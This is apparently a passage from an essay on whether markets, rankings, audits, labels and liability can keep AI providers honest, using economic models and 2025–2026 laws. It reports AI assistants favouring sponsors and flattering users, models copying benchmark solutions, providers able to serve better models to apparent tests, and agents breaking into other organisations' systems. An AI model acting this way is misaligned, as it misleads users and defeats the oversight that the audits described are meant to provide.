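A customer who cannot judge an AI service may still get a good one if enough other customers can judge it and the provider treats everyone alike. This is a strong argument for relying on the market, because most buyers don't need to judge quality themselves. The buyers who compare quality, and whose choices may pressure sellers to maintain it for everyone, are called the *informed minority*.

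### How a minority can discipline sellers

Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that courts and legislators should ask whether enough buyers compare products to make sellers compete for them, not whether the typical consumer is well informed. A busy shop cannot easily tell which customers have also visited its rivals, so it has to offer everyone the price and terms that will keep the customers who compare.

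Their example is the market for electric clothes dryers. Suppose each dryer costs a shop $200, the shop's fixed costs come to another $200 per dryer at full capacity, and no customer will pay more than $500. The competitive price is $400, which just covers both costs. A shop that charged $500 would have $300 from each sale to put towards its fixed costs instead of $200, so it could break even with two-thirds of its usual sales. If more than a third of customers compare prices, the shop loses more than a third of its sales and the increase doesn't pay. In general, the share of customers who compare must exceed

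1 − F / [s(L − c)],

where F is the shop's fixed costs, s the number of dryers it sells at full capacity, L the most that customers will pay and c the cost of one more dryer. Here F/s is 200, L is 500 and c is 200, which gives 1 − 200/300, or one-third. Schwartz and Wilde cite evidence that at least 35 percent of people who buy such appliances visit two or more shops.

The same reasoning applies to quality. Suppose an AI provider earns 8 a month from each subscriber and could save 2 by giving less thorough answers. If only informed subscribers notice and leave, the provider earns 10 from each of the rest, so the change is profitable unless more than a fifth of subscribers leave. The share needed to deter it is the saving divided by the sum of the saving and the original profit. For a saving of 0.10, about 1.2 percent would be enough. A small informed group can therefore deter cheating that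 saves little when each customer is profitable, but it takes a larger group to deter cheating that saves a lot.

Schwartz and Wilde's argument holds only if the people who compare want roughly what everyone else wants, sellers can't single them out for better treatment, and buyers can judge the product. Schwartz and Wilde think it extends to goods that people buy often, such as milk, because a shopper can get to know the brands within a week. They admit that it is little help in understanding experience goods that people seldom buy.

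Credence attributes such as honesty and loyalty are even harder to judge, because shopping around does not reveal them. Only people who run proper tests could form an informed minority, and the tests described in earlier sections often need hundreds of answers.

### Who reads the licence?

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether an informed minority of shoppers reads software licences, which set out what buyers may do with a program and what the seller owes them. They tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

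If 0.2 percent of buyers are informed, a seller that earns $20 on each sale would profit from any hidden cut that saved more than about 4 cents per sale. In a 2009 working paper with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of promising maintenance and support. They found that a seller would do better to lose every buyer who reads the licence than to offer this one term, and that this would probably hold even if such readers were ten to a hundred times as common.

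A defender of the market could reply that licences are an unusually hard case, because they are long and dull and most buyers will never need them. Many more people probably try two chatbots than read two licences. The few readers in the working paper were also somewhat selective, opening the licences of small companies and free software more often than those of established firms. Other shoppers may have trusted established firms' reputations, and Bakos and colleagues note that reputation could keep licence terms fair even if nobody reads them.

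But their explanation for the low readership also applies to AI. Opening a rival's licence takes a few seconds, so they conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it. If an AI provider published full records of its safety tests, few customers would read them and fewer would know what they implied.

### Do business buyers protect consumers?

Banks, hospitals and software companies can afford to test what they buy. If a bank finds that a model sometimes reveals account numbers and the developer retrains it, families who use the same model benefit too. Expert buyers protect others most reliably when a flaw is in the shared model and nobody wants it.

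Schwartz and Wilde use the example of a widget shop to show why expert buyers protect other customers only if both groups buy the same product. Half of the shop's 100 customers can tell a good widget from a bad one. If the shop stocks 50 of each, the experts want 50 good widgets and the other customers, who choose at random, want 25 good and 25 bad, so the shop needs 75 good widgets. If it then stocks 75 good and 25 bad, the other customers pick good ones three-quarters of the time, and demand for good widgets rises to 87.5. The shop is always short of good widgets until it sells nothing else or gives up on the experts. Schwartz and Wilde expect shops to specialise, with some selling only good widgets and others selling only bad ones at a lower price.

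The experts in this example help the other buyers because everyone takes widgets from the same shelf. An AI provider produces each answer separately, after identifying the account that sent the request. It can send a large company's requests to its best model and a free user's to a cheaper one, so the free user has no chance of getting the better answer by luck.

Providers already openly divide customers by price. ChatGPT shows advertisements only to users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, so a business on a higher tier has little reason to test whether advertising affects the answers on the lower ones. A provider could also treat customers within a tier differently. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. A provider that wanted to cheat could similarly give its best service to accounts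 whose requests look like tests.

Schwartz and Wilde saw this danger in new car sales, where a salesman spends enough time with each customer to guess how much she knows, but they did not think it was a serious problem yet. In one study they cite, researchers posed as buyers, and dealers quoted a poorly dressed Black man an average of $82 more than a well-dressed one, a difference of about 2 percent. But software can now classify millions of customers at almost no cost, without using a salesman's expensive time.

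Businesses may also want different things than consumers do. A company may value an assistant that keeps a record of what its employees ask, which the employees may dislike. It will probably test whether the assistant protects confidential data before testing whether it flatters people who ask about family conflicts. Competition for business customers could therefore make AI systems more secure but no less sycophantic.

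### What a reputation is worth

Even if few customers can detect cheating, one of them can tell the others. Users who noticed that Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions published what they saw, and xAI changed the model's instructions. Reputation can therefore protect customers who have never compared two products.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983) developed the standard economic account of how reputation keeps sellers honest. A seller stays honest if the future business it would lose by cheating is worth more than the profit from cheating now. Honest sellers must therefore earn a premium, because a firm that makes no extra profit from its reputation loses nothing by ruining it. Shapiro explained the premium as a return on an investment. A new firm has to sell high-quality goods at a low price until customers recognise their quality, and the later premium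 repays the early losses.

Let m be the extra profit that a reputation for honesty brings in each period, and G the one-time gain from cheating. If the provider cheats, customers find out with probability q, and from the next period onwards it loses the premium for good. Let d, the discount factor, be what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth to the firm today. The lost premiums are then worth

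dm + d²m + d³m + … = m × d/(1 − d).

The provider loses this amount only if customers find out, so its expected loss is q times as large. Honesty pays when

G ≤ q × d/(1 − d) × m.

If d is 0.95, d/(1 − d) is 19. When customers always discover cheating, a premium of 1/19 of G, or about 5 percent of G, is enough to keep the provider honest. When they discover it one time in a hundred, the premium must be 100/19, or about 5.3 times G. The same condition applies to a provider that plans to cheat in every period until customers catch it, since each period brings the same gain and the same risk.

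| Discount factor (d) | Premium needed if customers always find out | If they find out 10% of the time | If they find out 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25% of G | 2.5 × G | 25 × G |
| 0.95 | 5.3% of G | 53% of G | 5.3 × G |
| 0.99 | 1.0% of G | 10% of G | 1.0 × G |

The formula assumes that a seller caught cheating loses its whole premium, which is a favorable assumption for the market. If a scandal cost the seller only a tenth of its premium, every figure in the table would be ten times as large.

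AI providers can have many users, which should make reputation work well. Suppose a million people use an assistant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering and proving that it cheats. If their chances are independent, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed. A large provider may therefore face a q close to 1 for faults that one person can demonstrate, such as Grok's visible searches.

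But a provider's size does not help in the same way when one customer's experience cannot prove the fault, as with an assistant that slightly favours a sponsor's shoes. For these faults, q depends on how much outsiders test, so it may be tiny even for a provider with a billion customers.

Reputation also protects customers better when companies care more about future profits. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account, usually kept its place for only a few months. A company that expects to fall behind soon has less to gain from a good reputation next year. But a company's name outlasts its models, and a company with several products has more to lose from a scandal than the sales of a single model.

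Buyers also need other providers they can switch to. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fall is equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to nearly five. Competition makes it easier to punish a dishonest provider, but it can also reduce the price premium that gives a provider a reason to stay honest. Du finds that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but providers' costs fell too, so the price alone does not show how their profits changed.

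Some customers pay much more for established products. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can supply, handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter even though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

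The difference could include a premium for trust, but customers could also be paying for speed, convenience or skills that the benchmarks don't measure. The difference encourages honesty only if customers would stop paying it when they learned that a seller had been dishonest. A good reputation may also be undeserved, as it was for the stock-forecasting algorithm in the experiment by Hanaki and colleagues.

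### Can customers rely on rankings?

Rankings could make reputation more accurate by letting one group of testers inform millions of buyers. Chatbot Arena is among the best known. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a strength and that the chance of model A beating model B is

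a / (a + b),

where a and b are their strengths. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if they never meet.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one available to the public, so a buyer who relied on the ranking could receive a different model.

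Testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score raises a company's score even when the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points. If this is a 95 percent margin, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score could expect to gain about 20 points by chance. In practice, versions also differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

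Some providers also received more of the Arena's data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open models combined. In their experiment, raising Arena data to 70 percent of a model's training mixture increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little with other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. This is a reason for caution, though the researchers could check the test with identical copies directly.

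Even with perfect rules, the Arena would still measure what voters prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models perform in long tasks with serious consequences. People often rate flattering answers more highly, so a sycophantic model could earn a high rank by the Arena's own standard. Voters are no better than other customers at detecting a plausible falsehood or a hidden sponsor, so millions of votes make the ranking more precise but don't make it a measure of honesty.

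Coding benchmarks can be flawed too, although they should be more reliable because a computer can run the programs that the models write. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least 59.4 percent of those problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

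Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one problem's identification code, reproduced details of the problem and the exact correction. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

A few months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and experienced engineers flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable.

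The best models had meanwhile improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on the public tasks in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3 percent must include some broken ones, which models can pass because some tests accept incomplete programs. A model can also get an answer without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

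These audits are partly encouraging, since experts found the faults and published them. OpenAI did so even though its own models compete on these benchmarks. But buyers had already relied on the scores, which measured something experts can check by running a program. Ranking models on honesty would require agreement on what a model had reason to think false, and no automatic test of its code can supply that.

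Researchers have published comparisons that bear on honesty and loyalty, including those by Cheng and colleagues on flattery and by Wu and colleagues on sponsored flights. A careful buyer could learn from them, but they go out of date when providers replace the models. A loyalty ranking would also have to test each provider's finished service, including the instructions that customers cannot see.

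### What customers do in practice

According to the dollar-vote argument, customers will leave worse products for better ones, and many business customers do change models. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. Developers who build better models can evidently win customers quickly.

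Programmers tended to choose models close to the best available, while customers who wanted translation or role-play often used much weaker and cheaper ones. This suggests that buyers can match a model's visible skills to their needs, as a defender of the market would expect.

Other findings suggest that most firms compare less than the turnover implies. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the study used only one model. Most of those that used several gave more than 90 percent of their work to one. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic took most of its business from older Sonnet models and little from rivals, so some of the turnover among leading models comes from customers upgrading within one company's range.

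*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that customers tended to stay with a model that met their needs early, which it calls a "Glass Slipper" effect. Usage figures don't show whether these customers stay because they tested the alternatives and chose well, or because they have built their software around one model and don't want to test another.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond when companies sell the same model at different prices. A 1 percent price cut by one provider raised its use by slightly more than 1 percent. If customers regarded the providers as interchangeable, even a small cut should have won much more business. Customers may value speed and reliability, overlook small price differences, or suspect that the cheaper copy is worse. That suspicion would be reasonable given the research on model substitution, but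 the data cannot show how many customers had it.

This evidence comes mainly from developers who buy access by the token. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter's share of that market at just under 1 percent, and its users chose a service designed to make switching easy. People with a monthly subscription to one chatbot may compare products much less.

The consumer boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 was closer to a vote in one respect, because people who join a boycott state their reasons. When a customer simply cancels, the company has to guess whether they disliked the answers, the price or the company itself. But people can only boycott a company over something they know about, so a boycott can punish a decision that has been in the news but not a hidden bias in the company's answers.

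OpenAI's revenue appears to have grown quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The press reported annualized revenue of more than $40 billion on 13 August, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion on 29 September. A critic of the market might conclude that customers don't care about safety.

The figures are too weak for that conclusion. The later one came from unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured revenue the same way. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in between, which gave customers a new reason to buy. Nobody knows how many of them had heard about the attack, or what they would have spent if it had not happened. Even though sales soared, the incident cost OpenAI $5 billion a year if revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, and nothing if it would have reached $70 billion anyway.

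Customers who knew about the attack may also have decided that it did not affect them, because the victim was another company. Their purchases would then have been informed but would have given no evidence about the interests of the people the agents might attack next.

### Could AI agents do the shopping?

AI agents might become the informed buyers that the market lacks. Bakos and colleagues concluded that shoppers ignore licences because they take too much effort to read and understand. An agent can read a licence in seconds, compare it with ten others and explain the differences. It could also check a seller's claim about which model it provides, since a test for model substitution may cost less than a dollar. If a third of customers used competent agents, sellers in a market like the one for clothes dryers would have to compete for those customers.

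Experiments so far give little reason to assume that AI agents will be competent buyers. In Erlei and Meub's simulations, GPT-5.1 buyers understood the market's rules but looked mainly at prices and ignored sellers' incentives to cheat. Agents may be better at comparing terms sellers must state openly, such as prices and refund policies, than at judging whether sellers will keep their promises.

Agents also face most of the obstacles that people face. An agent that reads a hundred test reports cannot learn about a model's loyalty if none of them contains that information. It could run its own tests, but a seller might recognise them and serve its best model until they ended. A seller that could tell agents from people could also offer better terms only to agents, so people who shop without one would no longer benefit from other shoppers' agents.

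The customer then has to judge the agent. Its competence may become clear from some purchases, but its loyalty is a credence attribute. The assistants in the flight experiments were simple shopping agents, and most of them usually favoured the sponsor. A customer who used one because she knew little about airlines would have relied on an adviser she understood even less. An agent supplied by an AI developer has a further conflict of interest if she asks it which developer's services to buy.

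An agent does not have to be perfect to be worth using. Suppose a customer who chooses alone gets the better of two products half the time. A loyal agent would choose it 90 percent of the time, and a disloyal one, which favours a sponsor, 30 percent of the time. If L is the chance that her agent is loyal, she benefits from using it when

0.9L + 0.3(1 − L) > 0.5,

which is true when L is greater than one-third. She could therefore gain even from an agent she had serious doubts about. But she needs some basis for her estimate of L, and her purchases won't supply one if she cannot tell afterwards which product was better.

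The number of purchases also matters. An agent that handles all of a customer's shopping earns its provider a continuing income, so the provider has more to lose if she discovers a single choice biased in its favour. The provider also has many more chances to profit from such choices. A gain of 2 on one purchase might not be worth risking her subscription, but the same gain on each of 100 purchases a year could be, especially if each biased choice looks sensible when she reviews it.

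## Can audits, labels and liability do what purchases cannot?

Customers don't have to detect hidden quality themselves if sellers have a reason to reveal it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers often have one, because customers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. If their argument held for AI, providers would publish how honest and safe their systems are without a law requiring it, and customers would only have to read the results.

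### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose four providers know how often their assistants admit uncertainty when they should: 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. Customers know these four figures but not which provider each belongs to, and they will pay 1 for every percentage point they expect. If all four stay silent, each can charge 75, the average. The two best providers can charge more by publishing, so they do. Customers now expect 65 from the other two, so the provider with 70 publishes as well. Only the provider with 60 stays silent, and customers can work out its figure because they know the other three.

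Economists call this process unraveling. It works if customers can trust the published figures, publishing costs little, every provider has a figure to publish, and customers draw the right conclusion when a provider publishes nothing. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on these conditions. It assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that prices follow the average customer's estimate.

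| Circumstances | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | Only the very worst provider |
| Publishing costs 10 per customer | Providers scoring below 20 |
| Publishing costs 10, and only a quarter of customers understand the figures | Providers scoring below 80 |
| Publishing is free, but half of customers assume a silent provider is average | Providers scoring below 33 |
| Publishing is free, but half of providers have never tested their systems | The untested ones, and tested ones scoring below 41 |

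In the second row, a provider that scores 20 gains nothing by publishing. Customers would value its product at 20 instead of 10, the average for providers that don't publish, but publishing costs as much as that difference. In the third row, three-quarters of customers ignore the figures, so a provider gets only a quarter of the benefit, and publishing is profitable only for the best fifth of providers.

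The last row fits AI particularly well, because customers can't tell a silent provider that has found a problem from one that never looked.

If nobody can check the figures, the argument fails altogether. A provider that scores 60 can then publish 90, so sensible customers will ignore every figure, including the true ones.

Food companies roughly fit the pattern in the table. Research reviewed by Erlei and colleagues found that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. Mandatory labels shifted demand by showing buyers which foods were less healthy. Publishing restaurants' hygiene grades improved kitchen hygiene and brought more customers to the cleaner restaurants. But public report cards also led some healthcare providers to improve their results by selecting healthier patients. An AI developer could similarly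 improve its results by choosing easier tests. Erlei and colleagues note that most of this evidence concerns experience goods that are fairly simple to regulate.

### Evidence before advertising

A government can make published claims more believable by punishing false ones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The rule goes back to a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer. The FTC reasoned that a manufacturer can test its product far more cheaply than each of its customers can. The rule covers all objective claims, but it matters most for those that customers can't check. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do.

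The FTC applied this rule to AI in a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general writing, little better than chance. An order finalized in August 2025 bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A teacher who checked essays with the tool might never have learned whether a pupil or an AI wrote them, so she could have used it for years without discovering how inaccurate it was.

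The rule applies only to claims a company chooses to make. A company that advertises a low rate of flattery needs evidence, but one that never mentions flattery does not. Vague praise, such as calling an assistant a thoughtful companion, is hard to challenge because no test could prove it false. The rule makes disclosed figures more reliable, but customers still have to work out what it means when a company discloses none.

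### What each remedy asks of the buyer

Governments can also require labels or audits, set a minimum standard, or make providers pay for harm. These remedies ask different things of buyers.

| Remedy | What the buyer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | To notice it and understand it | Providers improve what the label measures and neglect the rest |
| Audit | To trust the auditor | The auditor may want to please whoever pays |
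| Minimum standard | Nothing | One rule covers people with very different needs |
| Liability | Harm that she can prove | Harm that nobody notices costs the provider nothing |

A label is useful to people who can act on it. Accuracy labels in the AI lemons experiment helped participants choose better systems, but the warnings about flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues tested barely changed the flattery's influence. An audit can reduce a long technical report to a verdict that anyone can understand, but then the buyer has to judge the auditor instead of the product.

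A minimum standard protects even people who have never heard of it, but some customers end up paying for quality they don't need. Suppose that making an assistant more reliable costs 5 per customer. Of every 100 customers, 20 ask medical questions and value the improvement at 20 each, while the other 80 mostly write birthday messages and value it at 1 each. Requiring it for everyone costs 500 and brings benefits of 480. Requiring it only for medical use costs 100 and brings benefits of 400, but the regulator then has to decide which conversations are medical.

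In their model of two AI providers, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these remedies are not interchangeable. Certification increases the share of customers who reward quality. A minimum standard removes the worse product, and they think it suits uses where the stakes are high for everyone. Liability makes the worse product more expensive to supply, so it can work even if customers understand nothing about quality. With the earlier numbers, if only 30 percent of customers understood a certificate and liability cost the unreliable firm an extra 2 per customer, a rival that became reliable would break even.

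### Who pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The factories traditionally chose and paid these auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with 473 factories.

About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate reports.

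Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as if the auditors had decided on the result first. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

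The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they get their work and pay. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors might have stayed dishonest if the only change had been to pay them from a central fund, with nobody repeating their measurements.

Another problem with voluntary audits is that the companies that most want a certificate may be the ones customers have most reason to distrust. Suppose a seal of approval costs a website 2. The seal brings an honest, well-known site 1 in extra business and a dubious site 3, because more of the dubious site's visitors would otherwise have left. If the certifier approves everyone, only dubious sites will buy the seal. If it rejects more than a third of the dubious sites and keeps their fees, those sites will stop applying.

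In a 2011 study of website trust seals, Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against data from automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known privacy certifier, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem was TRUSTe's lax checks rather than seals in general.

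In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping its promised annual check in more than 1,000 cases. A site's customers could not have known, because the seal looked the same whether or not anyone had checked the site that year.

### The Illinois audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require these audits.

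The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers". These companies train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

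The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. These rules are stricter than a simple duty to get audited, but they leave one of Gujarat's problems unsolved, because a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire someone else next year. The market is also tiny, and an auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

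Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat experiment. The state's emergency management agency is already allowed to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. With a change in the law, it could pay auditors from such fees, assign them to developers at random and have a second team repeat part of their work. Repeating an AI audit would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement, though, because the second team might disagree with the first about what counts as adequate testing.

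The audits will also cover much less than customers might assume. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards. The law lists topics that every framework must cover, but a developer that promises little on each can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

"Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An assistant that flatters its users, bluffs about medicine or favours a sponsor's flights could pass every audit. The law treats deception as a critical safety incident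 only when a model deceives its developer to get around that developer's controls.

The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but most of its definitions of such incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal caused none of these, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it unless the agent had also deceived the company.

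The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes. A public finding that the company broke its own safety promises might cost it more, if customers and investors cared.

### California and the White House

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to decide how they qualify. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*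 (2026).

AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill's conflict-of-interest rule. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit.

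Edelman's findings are more relevant to California than to Illinois. Illinois requires every large developer to have an audit, so customers can't use an audit to tell which developers would have volunteered. Under California's SB 813, the companies that volunteer could be the most careful or the ones that face the most doubt. California's main protection against a repeat of TRUSTe is its power to suspend auditors who perform badly. This will work only if someone checks the audits, since customers are unlikely to know when an auditor has missed something.

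The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by President Trump and six AI companies on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to outside audits, internal controls and a team to oversee those controls, among other measures. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

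The accord will probably produce audits a year before Illinois does. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the milestones that CNA lists requires the company to publish the findings. A customer may therefore learn only that an audit took place. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

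### When can a victim prove it?

Liability asks nothing of customers when they buy, and it can protect strangers as well.

Liability is a weak incentive when victims struggle to prove their claims. Suppose a provider could spend $2 per customer on a safeguard that prevents $10 in expected harm. If every victim won full compensation, the provider would buy the safeguard. If fewer than one in five did, paying the occasional claim would be cheaper. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding successful claimants more than they lost, but only if some claims succeed.

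Many of the harms described in earlier sections would never reach a court. A woman who fell out with her sister after an assistant flattered her would struggle to show that its advice was to blame. A traveller who paid twice as much for a sponsored flight might have a clearer case, but she would first have to discover the sponsorship, and her loss would probably be too small to justify a lawsuit. When the harm is very large, the company may be unable to pay for it. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent that damage. None of these problems arose in the laboratory markets, because software enforced liability there.

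The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is meant to make it easier for claimants to prove their case. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Claimants depend on those national laws, so they may stay under the old rules for longer in a country that adopts the directive late.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless, though it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove,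 the claimant may need to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by an assistant's advice about his tablets might therefore have a claim, but the traveller who overpaid for her flight would not. A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can't escape simply because it never looked for the defect, so it has one less reason to avoid looking.

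American state safety laws give individuals less recourse. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar people from suing under their new acts, which only the attorney general can enforce. Under California's SB 813, however, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider whether the company had an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

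### Proving which model ran

Technology can reduce the need for trust. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer chip that can prove what software it is running. To make a model verifiable, its developer publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. Changing even one number in the files would change the code. When a provider loads the model, the chip calculates the hash itself and signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the two codes.

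Unlike the statistical tests for model substitution, this method could reveal a single request sent to a different model. A provider also could not cheat by recognising test questions and sending only those to the advertised model, since every answer could come with its own proof.

A provider could also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's files. The customer then doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that such proofs aren't yet practical for large language models because they require far too much extra computing. Secure chips slow a model down much less, but providers have to own suitable equipment and agree to use it.

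Secure chips can also be defeated. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that let someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys and forge these proofs. Customers need protection from the provider, and the provider or its data centre has that access.

Even a perfect proof shows only which model ran. A model that flatters its users or favours a sponsor would pass the check as long as it was the model the provider had promised. The proof might also miss a change in the provider's standing instructions to the model, unless the chip measured those too. In credence goods terms, secure hardware provides verifiability, which helped buyers much less than liability did in laboratory experiments.

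But the proof would make other remedies more useful. If an auditor spent a month testing a model for hidden loyalties and published the model's hash with the results, customers could use the proof to confirm that they were using the same model. Without the proof, a developer could submit its best version for testing and sell another, a problem that also affected Chatbot Arena. The audit would not cover an updated model, so frequent updates would require frequent audits.

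### Are regulators better informed than customers?

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised a common argument for regulation, in which economists found that a real market fell short of an ideal one and concluded that the government should step in. He called this the "nirvana approach" because it assumed that the government would act as the ideal required. His target was an essay by Kenneth Arrow on how markets fail to support invention. Demsetz thought economists should instead compare real markets with real governments.

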